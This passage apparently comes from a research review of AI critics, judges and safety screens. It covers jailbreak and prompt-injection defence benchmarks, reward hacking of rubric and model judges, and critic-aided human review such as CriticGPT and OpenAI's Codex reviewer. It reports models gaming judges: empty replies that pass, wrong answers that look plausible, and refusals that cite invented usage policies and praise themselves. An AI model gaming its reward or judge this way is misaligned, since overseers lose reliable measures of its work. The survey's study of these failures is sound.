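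Bai and colleagues also tried asking for a revision without a critique. Critiques improved the harmlessness scores of smaller models but made no noticeable difference to large ones. The largest model's critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, yet its revisions were still generally less harmful. Most of the improvement may have come from the request to remove harmful content, a problem that Kamoi and colleagues found in similar experiments. This stage used no separate critic, so the experiment can't show whether one would have done better.

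Too much training in the second stage produced an early case of reward hacking. The model became overly harsh, or added stock reassurance such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies to provocative prompts.

### Screening answers before release

A developer can also screen each answer before a user sees it. *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which an evaluator, either the model that wrote the answer or a separate one, checks the answer against a list of safety rules and labels it safe or harmful. If the answer is labeled harmful, the system blocks it, generates another or substitutes a stock reply.

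Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, tested 16 defences on small open models. They tested Llama-3.1-8B on 50 harmful requests disguised using nine published attack methods, 200 undisguised harmful requests and 250 harmless ones. GPT-5-mini judged the answers, and people checked its verdicts on the disguised requests. The table shows five of the defences.

| Defence | Disguised harmful requests answered | Plain harmful requests answered | Harmless requests wholly or partly refused | Seconds per response |
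|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 2.5% | 8.0% | 13.6 |
| Self Eval (the model screens itself) | 17.8% | 3.5% | 5.2% | 14.4 |
| Self-Reminder (safety instructions in the prompt) | 6.4% | 2.0% | 22.0% | 14.7 |
| SafeProbing (tests the model's awareness of harm as it writes) | 5.1% | 2.0% | 6.4% | 15.5 |
| Aligner (a separately trained model revises answers) | 4.2% | 23.8% | 16.4% | 93.5 |
| Prompt Guard (a separate classifier) | 0% | 0% | 100% | 14.2 |

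Self-screening (Self Eval) halved the success rate of disguised requests without causing more wrongful refusals, but its effect varied greatly between attacks. It blocked all 20 requests that had succeeded without it under an attack that encodes the request, but only one of 20 under an attack that repeatedly refines the wording. It added little time. The recorded token count was slightly lower than with no defence, so the count may leave out the check itself.

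Aligner stopped far more disguised requests than Self Eval, but it also refused three times as many harmless requests and took over six times as long. Plain harmful requests were nearly ten times as likely to succeed with Aligner as with no defence, and it may have rewritten some refusals into harmful answers. The two methods differ in their weights, their training and what they do with an answer, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using a separate critic. SafeProbing, which has no separate critic writing a revision, gave a better balance than either.

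Prompt Guard's perfect record is worthless because it also blocked every harmless request. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) tested screens for prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that a model will read. Llama Prompt Guard 2 wrongly flagged only 6.5 per cent of harmless texts, but it caught just 23 per cent of direct injections and none of the indirect ones. LLM Guard, another separate screen, caught 41 per cent of direct injections and 66 per cent of indirect ones, but it wrongly flagged 42.8 per cent of harmless texts, which a measure of attack success alone would not show.

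Such classifiers are at least fast. *Exstill* (2026) cites 92.4 and 19.3 milliseconds per check for the two sizes of Prompt Guard 2, although *Utility Under Attack* measured about 200 milliseconds for similar detectors.

Classifiers that Anthropic trained for a specific set of rules did much better. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), researchers replayed a sample of prompts from people who had tried to break the system. An attack counted as successful if the answer was at least half as detailed as one from a model without safety training.

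| System | Attack success |
|---|---|
| No safety training | About 16% |
| Safety training | About 14% |
| With a classifier on the request | 2% |
| With classifiers on the request and the answer | 0.5% |

An improved version wrongly flagged about 1.74 per cent of real user traffic. The comparison shows that good separate classifiers add a lot to safety training, but it does not show that they beat self-critique, because it did not include a model screening its own answers.

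Attack-success rates from different studies are hard to compare because researchers define success differently. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) points out that an answer can contain toxic language without fulfilling the request, or fulfil it in neutral language. Model judges may also give credit to text that is irrelevant or only appears to comply. The evaluator JADES tries to prevent this by splitting the request into weighted sub-questions and scoring the answer on each.

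### Safe answers from compromised agents

An agent can do harm before it writes a final answer. Mia and colleagues tested this with three attacks on an agent that plans, stores memories and calls tools. Self Eval reduced the share of harmful final answers from between 11.5 and 25 per cent to zero under all three attacks.

The earlier steps stayed unsafe. Under an attack on the agent's memory, 96 per cent of memories were still unsafe, and under an attack on its planning, 94 per cent of plans were. Self Eval also roughly tripled the response time under the memory attack and quadrupled it under the planning attack. Mia and colleagues did not test Aligner or Prompt Guard on these attacks. A separate critic that reads only the final answer would also run too late to stop an earlier action.

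### Training against a rubric

Li and Shi's self-critic failed as a training signal, apparently because it raised false alarms. False approvals lead instead to reward hacking. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* separates two sources of this problem. The judge may misapply the scoring rubric, or the rubric may omit something that matters.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer medical and scientific questions. Each question had its own list of weighted criteria, and a judge model, called the verifier, marked which of them each answer met. One set of runs used GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, and another used the stronger gpt-oss-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then judged the same answers by the same criteria, but its judgments had no influence on training.

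Every 25 training steps, they calculated an exploitation rate:

exploitation rate = (weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel judges reject) / (weight of all newly credited criteria)

If the verifier starts crediting ten equally weighted criteria and the whole panel rejects four of them, the rate is 40 per cent. The rate also includes random mistakes by the verifier, so a rising rate is better evidence of exploitation than a high one.

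With GPT-4o-mini, the rate rose from 39 to 65 per cent on medical questions and from 63 to 75 per cent on science. With gpt-oss-120B, it stayed between 15 and 21 per cent on medicine and between 19 and 28 per cent on science, with no upward trend. The same difference appeared on HealthBench, a separate medical test, where the model trained with GPT-4o-mini had lost a quarter of its improvement by the end of training, while the one trained with gpt-oss-120B kept nearly all of its gain.

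The stronger verifier did not correct the rubric's flaws. On medical questions, the panel of three judges using the rubric preferred the model trained with gpt-oss-120B as the verifier to the original model on 85.8 per cent of prompts. Without the rubric, the same judges preferred the original on 78.4 per cent. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90 per cent of the rubric's weight was for including something, and under 9 per cent was for accuracy or leaving something out. Using gpt-oss-120B instead of GPT-4o-mini as the verifier more than halved the loss of overall quality but didn't eliminate it.

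The panel is an imperfect standard. Its members scored between 79 and 81 on a measure of agreement with human experts' marks, and gpt-oss-120B scored 80. Some of the credits that the panel rejected in the gpt-oss-120B runs may therefore have been correct. The researchers also trained only one model for most settings. Every verifier was separate from Qwen, so the study shows that separation doesn't prevent reward hacking, but it doesn't show whether self-judgement would have been worse.

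The researchers also found a way to tell when to stop training without using the panel's scores. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much less probability it assigned to those answers without the rubric. This difference usually shrinks as the model learns the rubric's criteria. With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, the difference stopped shrinking within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's scores, while the verifier's scores kept rising.

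### Giving the judge less to decide

About a third of the verifier errors in that study came from treating something as stated in the answer when it was not. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) designed a defence against this for questions about images. Where a criterion has a checkable value, such as a time on a clock, a model copies that value from the answer and a program compares it with the answer key. The model cannot see the key, because it might copy the right value from the key instead of the answer.

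Other criteria need a model as judge, which sees a written reference but not the image, so it can't work out the answer itself and credit the generator for it. Failing an essential criterion cancels the reward, so the generator can't make up for the failure with minor points.

Yu and colleagues report that the program checks and the hidden information reduced false approvals of bad answers. Across 15 tests, the trained model scored 0.8 to 1.7 points higher on average than one trained on final answers alone. The two training setups also differ in how much feedback the generator gets, so resistance to hacking may explain little of the gain. The method depends on answer keys and cannot catch a fault that no criterion covers.

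### Empty answers that pass

A model judge may approve text that contains no answer. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) gave seven judges 14 kinds of empty or irrelevant reply to 471 mathematics problems, along with the correct answers. One judge trained specifically to verify answers still accepted a single opening brace on 63 per cent of the problems and the words "Thought process:" on 61 per cent. Another, xVerify, accepted each kind of reply on at most 0.4 per cent of the problems.

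Lyu and colleagues then trained a small Qwen model against these judges and predicted which flaw it would exploit first. Their prediction rests on what they call exposure:

exposure = responses per training step × share that contain the pattern × share of those that the judge accepts

With 256 responses per step, a pattern that appears in 2 per cent of them and fools the judge 60 per cent of the time receives about three false rewards per step. In all 12 main runs where exploitation occurred, the pattern with the highest exposure spread first. The pattern most likely to fool the judge spread first in only six, because the generator has to produce a pattern before training can reward it.

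Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. Correct answers are rare there, so an accepted empty reply stands out from the rest of its group and training reinforces it strongly. Lyu and colleagues had also taught the generator these patterns beforehand. Without that preparation, no exploitation appeared within 300 steps, so the results don't show how often it would arise naturally.

A verifier's accuracy on real answers was a poor guide to whether generators could exploit it. The specially trained verifier was more accurate on these answers than the model it was made from, yet generators exploited it in all three runs on hard problems and exploited the original model in only one. In four runs, the researchers used a rule to reject one exploitable pattern, and each time the generator exploited another.

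### Answers that argue for themselves

A reply can also persuade a judge by assessing itself. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), judges built on Qwen3 supplied the reward for three generators, including Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers had trained the judges to imitate gpt-oss-120B, which also assessed the final generators in place of human evaluators.

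When judges gave a score without reasoning, the generator's scores from its own judge kept rising while its scores from gpt-oss-120B fell, a familiar sign of reward exploitation. With judges that reasoned first, both scores rose, but the researchers read the outputs and found that Llama had learned to refuse the request, cite a usage policy invented to fit the request, and add an assessment calling the refusal appropriate.

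These replies also fooled GPT-4.1, the judge in the public benchmark Arena-Hard-V2. They beat Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90 per cent of comparisons on creative writing and ranked above stronger commercial models. The scoring prompt for gpt-oss-120B already contained a rule and formatting safeguards against attempts to game the score. Detailed scoring guidelines written by gpt-oss-120B did not protect the judges that gave scores without reasoning.

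The generator, the training judge and the evaluators were all different models, but this separation gave little protection here. The training judge had learned from gpt-oss-120B's reasoning, which may explain why the trick worked on gpt-oss-120B, but less obviously why it worked on GPT-4.1. Liu and colleagues did not test a generator judging itself.

### Judges from the same and other families

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained models on their own verdicts. Qwen3 models answered school mathematics problems with their reasoning suppressed, then judged the answers without an answer key. The share of answers they accepted rose from 72 to 94 per cent, while the share that were correct stayed at 20 per cent.

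Dash and colleagues observed an "always-yes collapse", in which a model became a more lenient judge of its own work. Zhou's models also learned to write wrong answers that judges from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families accepted. When one judge from each family had to approve an answer, 55 per cent of the wrong answers still passed. Stronger judges didn't solve the problem, and neither did prompts to recompute the answer or using all three families during training.

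*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) allows a more direct comparison between families. The generator was a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters. Each judge answered yes or no to whether a solution to a school mathematics problem was right, without an answer key. The second column gives the chance that, before training, a judge would score a random right answer above a random wrong one.

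| Judge | Skill before training | Answers accepted, start → step 150 | Answers right, start → step 150 | Wrong answers accepted late in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.885 | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% | 47% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.842 | 60% → 88% | 33% → 30% | 76% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.829 | 59% → 94% | 33% → 21% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.844 | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% | 86% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.762 | 60% → 91% | 33% → 11% | 91% |

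In Wang's experiment, the judge that was hardest to fool came from the generator's own family, Qwen. If self-preference were the main weakness, the Qwen judges should have been the easiest to fool. Skill explains the results better, since more skilled judges tended to be fooled less across all 12 pairings. Llama-3.1-8B did resist better than Qwen2.5-3B at nearly equal skill, but it is also a much larger model. None of the judges had the generator's exact weights, so the experiment compares judges more and less closely related to the generator and doesn't test self-critique in the strict sense.

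The judges are not the only reason accuracy did not improve. When Wang rewarded this generator using the answer key instead, its accuracy did not detectably rise either. A larger generator, with 1.5 billion parameters, gained 5.4 points when rewarded using the answer key but had no detectable gain when rewarded by the judges.

Many of the accepted errors looked like ordinary work. In one solution that Qwen2.5-7B accepted, the generator correctly found that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but added these to get 31 instead of 41. Zhou argues that a judge shown a proposed answer tends to assess whether it looks plausible, and tested a "de-anchored" reward meant to remove the answer's influence. This reward kept false approvals at zero when used throughout training. The judge's ability still limits the reward's reliability, so it helps least on problems that the judge cannot solve.

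## Experiments with human reviewers aided by critics

More false alarms are acceptable from a critic that reports to a person than from one that supplies a reward, because the person can discard them. The critic's benefit depends on whether people can tell valid criticisms from invalid ones and whether finding more flaws improves their decisions.

### Finding more flaws in summaries

The earliest large test came from OpenAI, where Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained one model both to summarise a particular aspect of a text and to criticise such summaries (*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, 2022). In one example, a summary of a story's setting described a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that the kingdom was in a video game. The model learned by imitating contractors, who wrote about 15,000 critiques and made about 42,000 judgements of whether a critique was helpful.

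The researchers then asked contractors to list every flaw they could find in a summary. Some worked alone, while others saw up to eight critiques from the model, which they could copy and edit. The same model wrote some of the summaries, so its critiques of those were self-critique. Contractors wrote the others, producing an honest version and a misleading one with a flaw that was hard to spot.

| Measure | Without critiques | With critiques |
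|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 27% | 45% |
| Valid flaws reported per misleading summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Reported flaws that were valid | 73% | 71% |
| Model-written summaries in which the reviewer found a flaw | 54% | 78% |
| Average rating of model-written summaries, out of 7 | 5.6 | 4.9 |

Aided reviewers reported about 50 per cent more flaws overall. Most of the extra ones were minor, but the number of serious ones rose too. The contractors who wrote the misleading summaries judged which reported flaws were valid. The valid share barely changed, but with more flaws reported, the number of invalid ones per summary rose from about 0.2 to 0.4.

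In an earlier trial, reviewers spent about 6.3 minutes on a summary whether they saw no critiques or eight, but they reported 0.74 flaws per summary without critiques and 1.31 with them. The human time per reported flaw therefore fell from about 8.5 minutes to 4.8.

The critiques were less useful without a human reviewer. When the model revised its own summaries, giving it a critique worked better than simply asking it to improve them only if the model wrote several critiques and used the one it rated most helpful. Writing several revisions without critiques and keeping the best one seemed to work at least as well.

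### Can a model state the flaws it detects?

A critic can help a reviewer only with flaws that it puts into words. Saunders and colleagues wanted to know whether models detect flaws that they don't mention, so they compared three abilities on the same scale. For each question, the model writes two answers:

- **Generation (G):** the average quality of the model's answers.
- **Discrimination (D):** the quality of the answer that the model considers less likely to contain a flaw.
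- **Critique (C):** the quality of the answer a person would choose after seeing one critique of each, based on whether the critiques are valid and how severe the flaws are.

The difference between D and G is a version of the generation-verification gap. The difference between D and C is meant to show how much the model detects but leaves out of its critiques. Suppose one summary leaves out the video game and the other is sound. The model gives the first an 80 per cent chance of being flawed and the second 30 per cent, so it picks the second. But if its critique of the first mentions only a comma, and its critique of the second points out a small omission, a person relying on the critiques would pick the first.

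On summaries, D was higher than C, and the difference did not shrink as models got larger. D was also higher on logic formulas, but C was higher on six-digit addition and reading comprehension. All the tasks except summaries used a program in place of the person.

Neither result cleanly measures unstated knowledge. The outside check on whether each critique is valid can raise C above D. D may benefit from clues unrelated to any specific flaw, such as a writing style that often goes with poor answers.

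McAleese and colleagues found another reason for doubt when they trained classifiers to detect whether a program contained a planted bug. In the tenth of cases where their largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the bug about 54 per cent of the time. A model's yes-or-no judgement can therefore miss flaws that a written critique would reveal, so it's a poor upper limit on what a critic could tell a reviewer.

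### Training a critic on planted bugs

A critic that imitates human critiques is unlikely to raise problems that no contractor would have noticed. McAleese and colleagues trained CriticGPT on human rankings instead, and made the rankings easier by planting bugs:

1. A contractor edits a ChatGPT-written program to add a subtle bug, then describes the bug as if reporting it in a code review.
2. The contractor checks the bug against an existing critic. The aim is a bug that the critic misses at least once in three attempts.
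3. The same contractor ranks three model critiques alongside one based on the contractor's own description.
4. The researchers train a reward model on the rankings and use it to train the critic.

In one example, a function was supposed to return *n* separate empty lists. The contractor changed it to return `[[]] * n`, which repeats the same list *n* times, so changing one changes them all. A contractor who knows about this bug can easily tell whether a critique has found it. Rankings of critiques of unaltered programs were less consistent, and critics trained only on those rankings did much worse.

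This method needs a lot of human labour in advance. The paper's figures for the length of the training data imply that contractors planted and described bugs in about 7,300 programs and assessed about 45,000 model critiques, roughly half of which were of unaltered programs.

Longer critiques catch more bugs, but they also contain more invented ones. To control this trade-off, McAleese and colleagues used a search procedure that repeatedly makes the critic quote another passage of code and comment on it. The procedure produces 28 critiques of each program and picks the one with the highest score:

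score = reward model's score + *λ* × number of passages quoted

Suppose one critique has a reward-model score of 1.0 and quotes two passages, while a second has a score of 0.7 and quotes five. If *λ* is 0.05, the first critique scores higher, 1.10 to 0.95. If *λ* is 0.2, the second scores higher, 1.7 to 1.4. A developer can change *λ* without retraining the critic, but the researchers did not know which setting would help reviewers most.

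### The contractor, the critic and the team

McAleese and colleagues tested CriticGPT on naturally occurring errors in programs written by ChatGPT. Contractors compared critiques without knowing who had written them, but they had a description of the known error. The intervals below are 69 per cent confidence intervals, so the usual 95 per cent intervals would be about twice as wide.

| Comparison | First critique preferred | Interval |
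|---|---|---|
| CriticGPT against an unaided contractor | 62.8% | 60.5–65.1% |
| Contractor with CriticGPT against an unaided contractor | 60.4% | 58.0–62.8% |
| CriticGPT against ChatGPT | 62.7% | 59.6–65.8% |

CriticGPT beat unaided contractors by about as much as the team of contractor and critic did, so these figures don't show that adding a contractor improved the critiques overall. The team caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone, and its critiques contained fewer invented bugs and petty complaints, though still more than those of unaided contractors. A developer who only wants to find bugs could therefore use CriticGPT alone, but would still need to pay a contractor if the findings have to be reliable.

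A contractor had already found every error in this test, so the test leaves out the natural errors that people overlook, which are the ones they most need help with.

McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which was not code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, another contractor reviewed the answer with the critique in view. In 24 per cent of these cases, the reviewer confirmed a problem that substantially lowered the rating. In a separate trial without critiques, second reviewers gave similarly low ratings to only 6 per cent of the answers that the first reviewers had called flawless.

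This works out to about four human reviews for each serious problem found, instead of about 17. But the improvement could come from CriticGPT's choice of which answers people reviewed again, from the guidance in its critiques, or from both. Having other people review the flagged answers without the critiques would separate the two effects. It would also show whether the critiques had led some reviewers to lower ratings that were right the first time.

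### More flaws found, but not better decisions

Critics have a much weaker record of helping reviewers decide which of two answers is better, or whether to accept an answer. Saunders and colleagues first tried to help contractors choose between answers, and measured accuracy against the combined judgement of five unaided people. Critiques written by people significantly improved accuracy, but the improvement from model-written critiques was small enough to be due to chance.

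McAleese and colleagues ran a similar test with a more objective standard. Contractors saw two solutions to a competition programming problem and had 20 minutes to decide which one would pass the tests, without running any code. Critiques from an early GPT-4-sized critic made no significant difference. The researchers had sampled many solutions to find pairs that were hard for people to tell apart, and the critic could not spot the bugs in those pairs.

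A longer list of flaws may also do little to help a reviewer choose between two answers. If a critic finds one more minor flaw in each answer, the reviewer will think less of both but still choose the same one.

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied whether people can correct a model they know is usually right. They gave people arguments or research advice instead of critiques, so their results are only indirect evidence about critics. Both studies used two-choice questions about law, medicine and Lojban, a constructed language.

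In Study 1, 192 people recruited online each answered four questions, discussed them with GPT-3.5, then answered again. Half first read the model's arguments for both answers. In Study 2, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions. They read an answer by GPT-4, then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half also received a list of points to research, written by GPT-4 to help them check its answer.

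| Condition | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Study 1, before using the model | 55% |
| Study 1, after discussion with the model | 69% |
| Study 1, after arguments for both sides and discussion | 73% |
| Study 2, after the model's answer and research | 74% |
| Study 2, the same with suggested points to research | 73% |
| Study 2, research without any model (10 people) | 73% |
| The model alone, in both studies | 75% |

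Neither aid significantly improved overall accuracy. Participants in Study 2 would have done at least as well by accepting every answer from GPT-4. If they all used the full 20 minutes, they spent about 1,700 hours on research. They may have wasted some of that time on the suggested research points, since experts judged only about 40 per cent of these likely to help. In the first of the study's two waves, people who received the suggestions did slightly but significantly worse than those who didn't.

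In an unplanned analysis of Study 1, the arguments for both sides did help when the model was wrong. A critic could help similarly by giving the reviewer a reason to doubt the answer. Some people found such reasons themselves. In 72 conversations, they reached the right answer although the model had been wrong beforehand. In 40 of these, they caught the model contradicting itself or worked out the answer by questioning the model in different ways.

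### Do critiques anchor reviewers?

People anchor on a suggestion when it influences their later judgement too much. In Study 2 by Recchia and colleagues, people became more confident in GPT-4's answer after doing their own research, even when that answer was wrong. This happened in both waves of the study, although the second offered a $15 bonus for each correct answer. The researchers call this confirmation bias and suggest that people who verified one claim in the answer took that as support for its conclusion.

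That explanation is plausible, but a non-expert who researches a difficult question may find misleading evidence even without having seen an answer. The ten people who worked without a model were too few for a precise comparison, but their accuracy was close to that of the other groups, so there is no clear sign that seeing GPT-4's answer lowered accuracy overall.

A critique is more likely to anchor people on a supposed flaw than on the answer. The evidence that this happens is mixed:

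- **Accepting false criticisms.** In the study by Saunders and colleagues, reviewers edited only 15 per cent of the critiques they copied, but the share of valid flaws in their lists stayed about the same. With CriticGPT, contractors often deleted comments, but they still let through enough false ones to do worse on this measure than unaided contractors.
- **Missing other flaws.** Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments seldom added their own. They may have found nothing else, or the list may have looked complete. Either way, their reviews were more comprehensive than those of unaided contractors, so any such harm was smaller than the benefit.

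A better test would have some reviewers list flaws themselves before seeing the critic's list, and others start from the critic's list. If the first group found more flaws that the critic had missed, that would be evidence of anchoring. Adding some deliberately false critiques would measure how often reviewers accept them.

### Right verdict, wrong reason

Reviewers can also correctly reject an answer but misidentify what is wrong with it. To study this, researchers need to know the actual flaws. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) provides five datasets of correct and flawed solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming, law and Lojban, with experts' notes on the errors.

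They used the datasets to test models, not aided reviewers. GPT-4o was about as good as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini at recognising flawed solutions to graduate-level science questions, but much worse at identifying the flaw. They also checked how well experts did on several of the tasks:

| Work reviewed by experts | Right verdict | Flaw correctly identified |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to difficult medical questions | 57.7% | 34.4% |
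| Arguments about whether a program is correct | 92.2% | 59.6% |
| Legal arguments, sentence by sentence | 89.5% | 58.7% |
| Surgical arguments, sentence by sentence (majority of three clinicians) | 91.1% | 84.6% |
| Arguments about Lojban, sentence by sentence | 92.3% | 86.7% |

A model judged whether two descriptions referred to the same flaw, so some apparent failures may reflect differences in wording or valid flaws missing from the original notes. But the gaps are large enough that an experiment on aided reviewers should check the reviewers' reasons as well as their verdicts.

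The programming arguments are the closest to real critiques, because each explains why a program is right or wrong. Experts found problems in 323 of 648 GPT-4 arguments that had reached the right verdict. The researchers had told GPT-4 which verdict to defend in many of these arguments, so the share may be lower for ordinary critiques. When an argument reached the right verdict by faulty reasoning, an expert identified the known problem only 26 per cent of the time. A person who checks a critic's findings may therefore approve an explanation that would lead the generator to fix the wrong thing.

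### When a person is the critic

Another way to save labour is to have a model write and an expert criticise the result. *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (Cen, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this for detailed descriptions of short videos. A trained expert first labels details that are easy to miss, such as camera shake. A model then drafts a description, the expert writes what is wrong or missing and how to fix it, and the model revises the draft. The expert refines the critique until the revision is accurate.

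The expert no longer has to write 200 to 400 words from scratch, which can take more than ten minutes for a five-second clip. Cen and colleagues report that this method was faster and more accurate than editing descriptions by hand. But experts must label and critique every video, and the researchers first spent a year working with more than 100 film and design professionals to decide what a description should include.

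They also used the drafts, critiques and revisions from about 4,000 videos to train open models. To find out what makes a critique useful for training, they degraded the accuracy, completeness and constructiveness of the human critiques one at a time. Suppose a draft describes a still camera and a man raising his right hand, when the camera shakes and he raises his left. A good critique would correct both errors. An inaccurate one might report a zoom that didn't happen, an incomplete one might mention only the hand, and an unconstructive one might call the draft wrong without giving the correction. Cen and colleagues report that all three qualities affected how well the trained models performed.

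This result concerns critiques used as training material, so it does not show what a human reviewer needs from a critic. A reviewer who can see the video may only need to know where to look, whereas a model that keeps misreading the scene may need the correction.

### Experts and long work

The best evidence for aided review comes from contractors reviewing short pieces of text or code. Saunders and colleagues used paragraph-long summaries of passages up to about 3,800 tokens long, and each review took at most ten minutes. In CriticGPT's training data, the average altered answer was about 400 tokens long. McAleese and colleagues did not test programs spread over several files or bugs spread over many lines, so their task was simpler than reviewing the code changes that OpenAI's later code reviewer checks. The critics in both studies are much weaker than current models.

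When the work is long, a critic could save the reviewer more time by showing where to look, but its claims may also take longer to check. Many of the flaws in the summaries were omissions, which a reviewer can confirm only by finding the missing material in the source. When Saunders and colleagues added quotations linking each critique to the text, reviewers saved just under a minute but found no more flaws. Highlighting words that appeared in both the critique and the text saved almost as much time.

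Experts should be better at rejecting false criticisms, but they can also be swayed by what they believe about a model. In the medical part of *FindTheFlaws*, clinicians assessed GPT-4's answers to 319 questions, chosen because the model usually got them wrong. The researchers told the clinicians this only for the last 170 questions. One clinician then agreed with the model on 58 per cent of the questions, down from 69 per cent, and with the official answer on 58 per cent, up from 46. The other clinicians showed no significant change. This is weak evidence, because the questions before and after the warning were different. Still, telling reviewers how often a critic is wrong on similar work takes little effort if someone has already measured it.

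Measuring how much critics help reviewers of expert work takes many hours of expert time. Two clinicians assessed each of 319 medical questions, with a reported median of 29 minutes per assessment, or roughly 300 hours in total. Even so, 97 questions had no reliable answer because neither clinician agreed with the official one. To test a critic on long expert work, researchers would need similar labels for much longer documents, and would then need experts to review those documents with and without the critic.

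## Critics in deployed systems

Unlike researchers in most experiments, a company that deploys a critic usually doesn't know where the flaws are, so it measures what it can observe, such as how often people act on the critic's comments. It can learn from these figures whether people find the critic useful, but not how many flaws the critic misses.

### OpenAI's code reviewer

The best-documented example is the code reviewer that OpenAI trained as part of its Codex models, which Trębacz and colleagues described in December 2025. It reviews every change that OpenAI's engineers propose to the company's code. By October 2025 it was also reviewing more than 100,000 changes a day from outside users.

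CriticGPT and most other early reviewers were given only a short program, or the changed lines with a little surrounding code. Reviewing so little code is fast, but it can't show how a change affects the rest of the software. Suppose a programmer edits a function so that it returns nothing, instead of an empty list, when a search finds no results. The edit looks harmless by itself. A reviewer with access to the whole repository can find every place that uses the function, and one that can run code can test whether any of them now crashes.

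When Trębacz and colleagues gave GPT-5 both abilities, it caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms. Training a model specifically for review improved the results further. Experienced software engineers rated the comments, which were on recent changes to popular open-source projects. Their ratings are uncertain because it is hard to judge a comment on code that someone else maintains. In a talk about the system, Trębacz recalled dismissing comments as wrong and realising only after an hour's work that Codex was right.

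The designers wanted the reviewer to make a comment only if its expected value was positive:

expected value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose catching a bug now saves 120 minutes, checking a critic's comment takes 10, and a false alarm wastes another 20. The comment is then worth making if it has at least a 21 per cent chance of being correct. A style comment that would save only 5 minutes isn't worth making even if it is certainly correct. Trębacz and colleagues give a typo in a personal research notebook as an example of an issue not worth raising.

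Under the formula, a 1 per cent chance of being right is enough to justify a comment if the bug would waste 50 hours. The designers still accepted slightly lower recall for higher precision because they think developers will bypass a noisy tool, so a false alarm also reduces the value of later, correct comments. They call their balance "an opinionated guess" and let developers change it with written instructions.

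When training Codex to write code, OpenAI instead wants its automated checks to catch as many mistakes as possible, and Trębacz and colleagues consider false alarms acceptable. These checks can also use extra information about the task, whereas the shipped reviewer often has to infer what the developer intended. Trębacz and colleagues therefore treat the training checks and the shipped reviewer as separate systems.

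Trębacz and colleagues tolerate false alarms in training, which is hard to reconcile with Li and Shi's small experiment, where training failed, apparently because of false alarms. They publish no training results that would settle the matter. The harm may depend on which attempts the critic wrongly flags. A method such as GRPO compares several attempts at the same task, so a false alarm raised against all of them cancels out. But false alarms raised only against correct programs in an unusual style would teach the generator to avoid that style.

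### Can usage figures reveal a shared blind spot?

The reviewer comments on 36 per cent of the changes written entirely by Codex's cloud version. Authors edit their code after 46 per cent of those comments, compared with 53 per cent of comments on human-written changes. Trębacz and colleagues conclude that the reviewer is "similarly effective" on both kinds of change, though they acknowledge that the two may differ.

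The generator and the reviewer share a model, so Codex may miss the same error when reviewing code that it missed when writing it. The figures above can't rule this out, because they count only the comments the reviewer made. The invented numbers below give the same two percentages even though the reviewer misses far more bugs in Codex's code.

| | Human-written changes | Codex-written changes |
|---|---|---|
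| Real bugs | 200 | 200 |
| Bugs the reviewer reports | 120 | 60 |
| False alarms | 106 | 70 |
| Comments that lead to an edit | 53% | 46% |
| Recall | 60% | 30% |

The difference between 46 and 53 per cent isn't evidence of a blind spot either. Some engineers run the reviewer before they submit a change and fix the errors it finds. People may also be less willing to edit code they didn't write. The 36 per cent figure is also ambiguous without the matching figure for human-written changes, since a reviewer may have few comments because the code is good or because the reviewer misses the bugs.

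Trębacz and colleagues ran a controlled test on bugs that an earlier reviewer had reported and people had confirmed, varying how much the current reviewer could reason before answering. Even with a small fraction of the computation that the generator had used, the reviewer found a large share of the serious bugs. But its recall was consistently lower on code written by Codex, where it also fell more steeply as the reviewer's computation decreased.

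This result is consistent with a shared blind spot, but bugs in Codex's code may be harder for any reviewer to find. Running another company's reviewer on the same bugs would help separate the two explanations. If its recall fell just as much on Codex-written code, the bugs would probably be harder in general. But the test would still leave out any bug that the earlier reviewer had missed, which is where a lasting blind spot would show. Bugs found only after release would be a better sample.

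OpenAI has also seen fewer merged changes that later need a bug fix. The reviewer may have contributed, but better code generators may have too, and OpenAI has no comparison group because it runs the reviewer on every internal change. It could create one by withholding the reviewer's comments from a random sample of low-risk changes, then compare how often each group later needs a fix.

### Independent studies of review comments

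Public repositories allow outsiders to check how developers respond to AI reviewers. The results look contradictory until one compares what each team counted as success:

| Researchers | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trębacz and colleagues | Author edited the code after a comment | 46% on Codex-written changes, 53% on human-written ones |
| Cynthia and colleagues | Someone marked the comment as resolved | Copilot 72.9%, Cursor 67.2%, Codex 54.8% |
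| Zhong and colleagues | Suggested code entered the codebase | AI reviewers 16.6%, human reviewers 56.5% |

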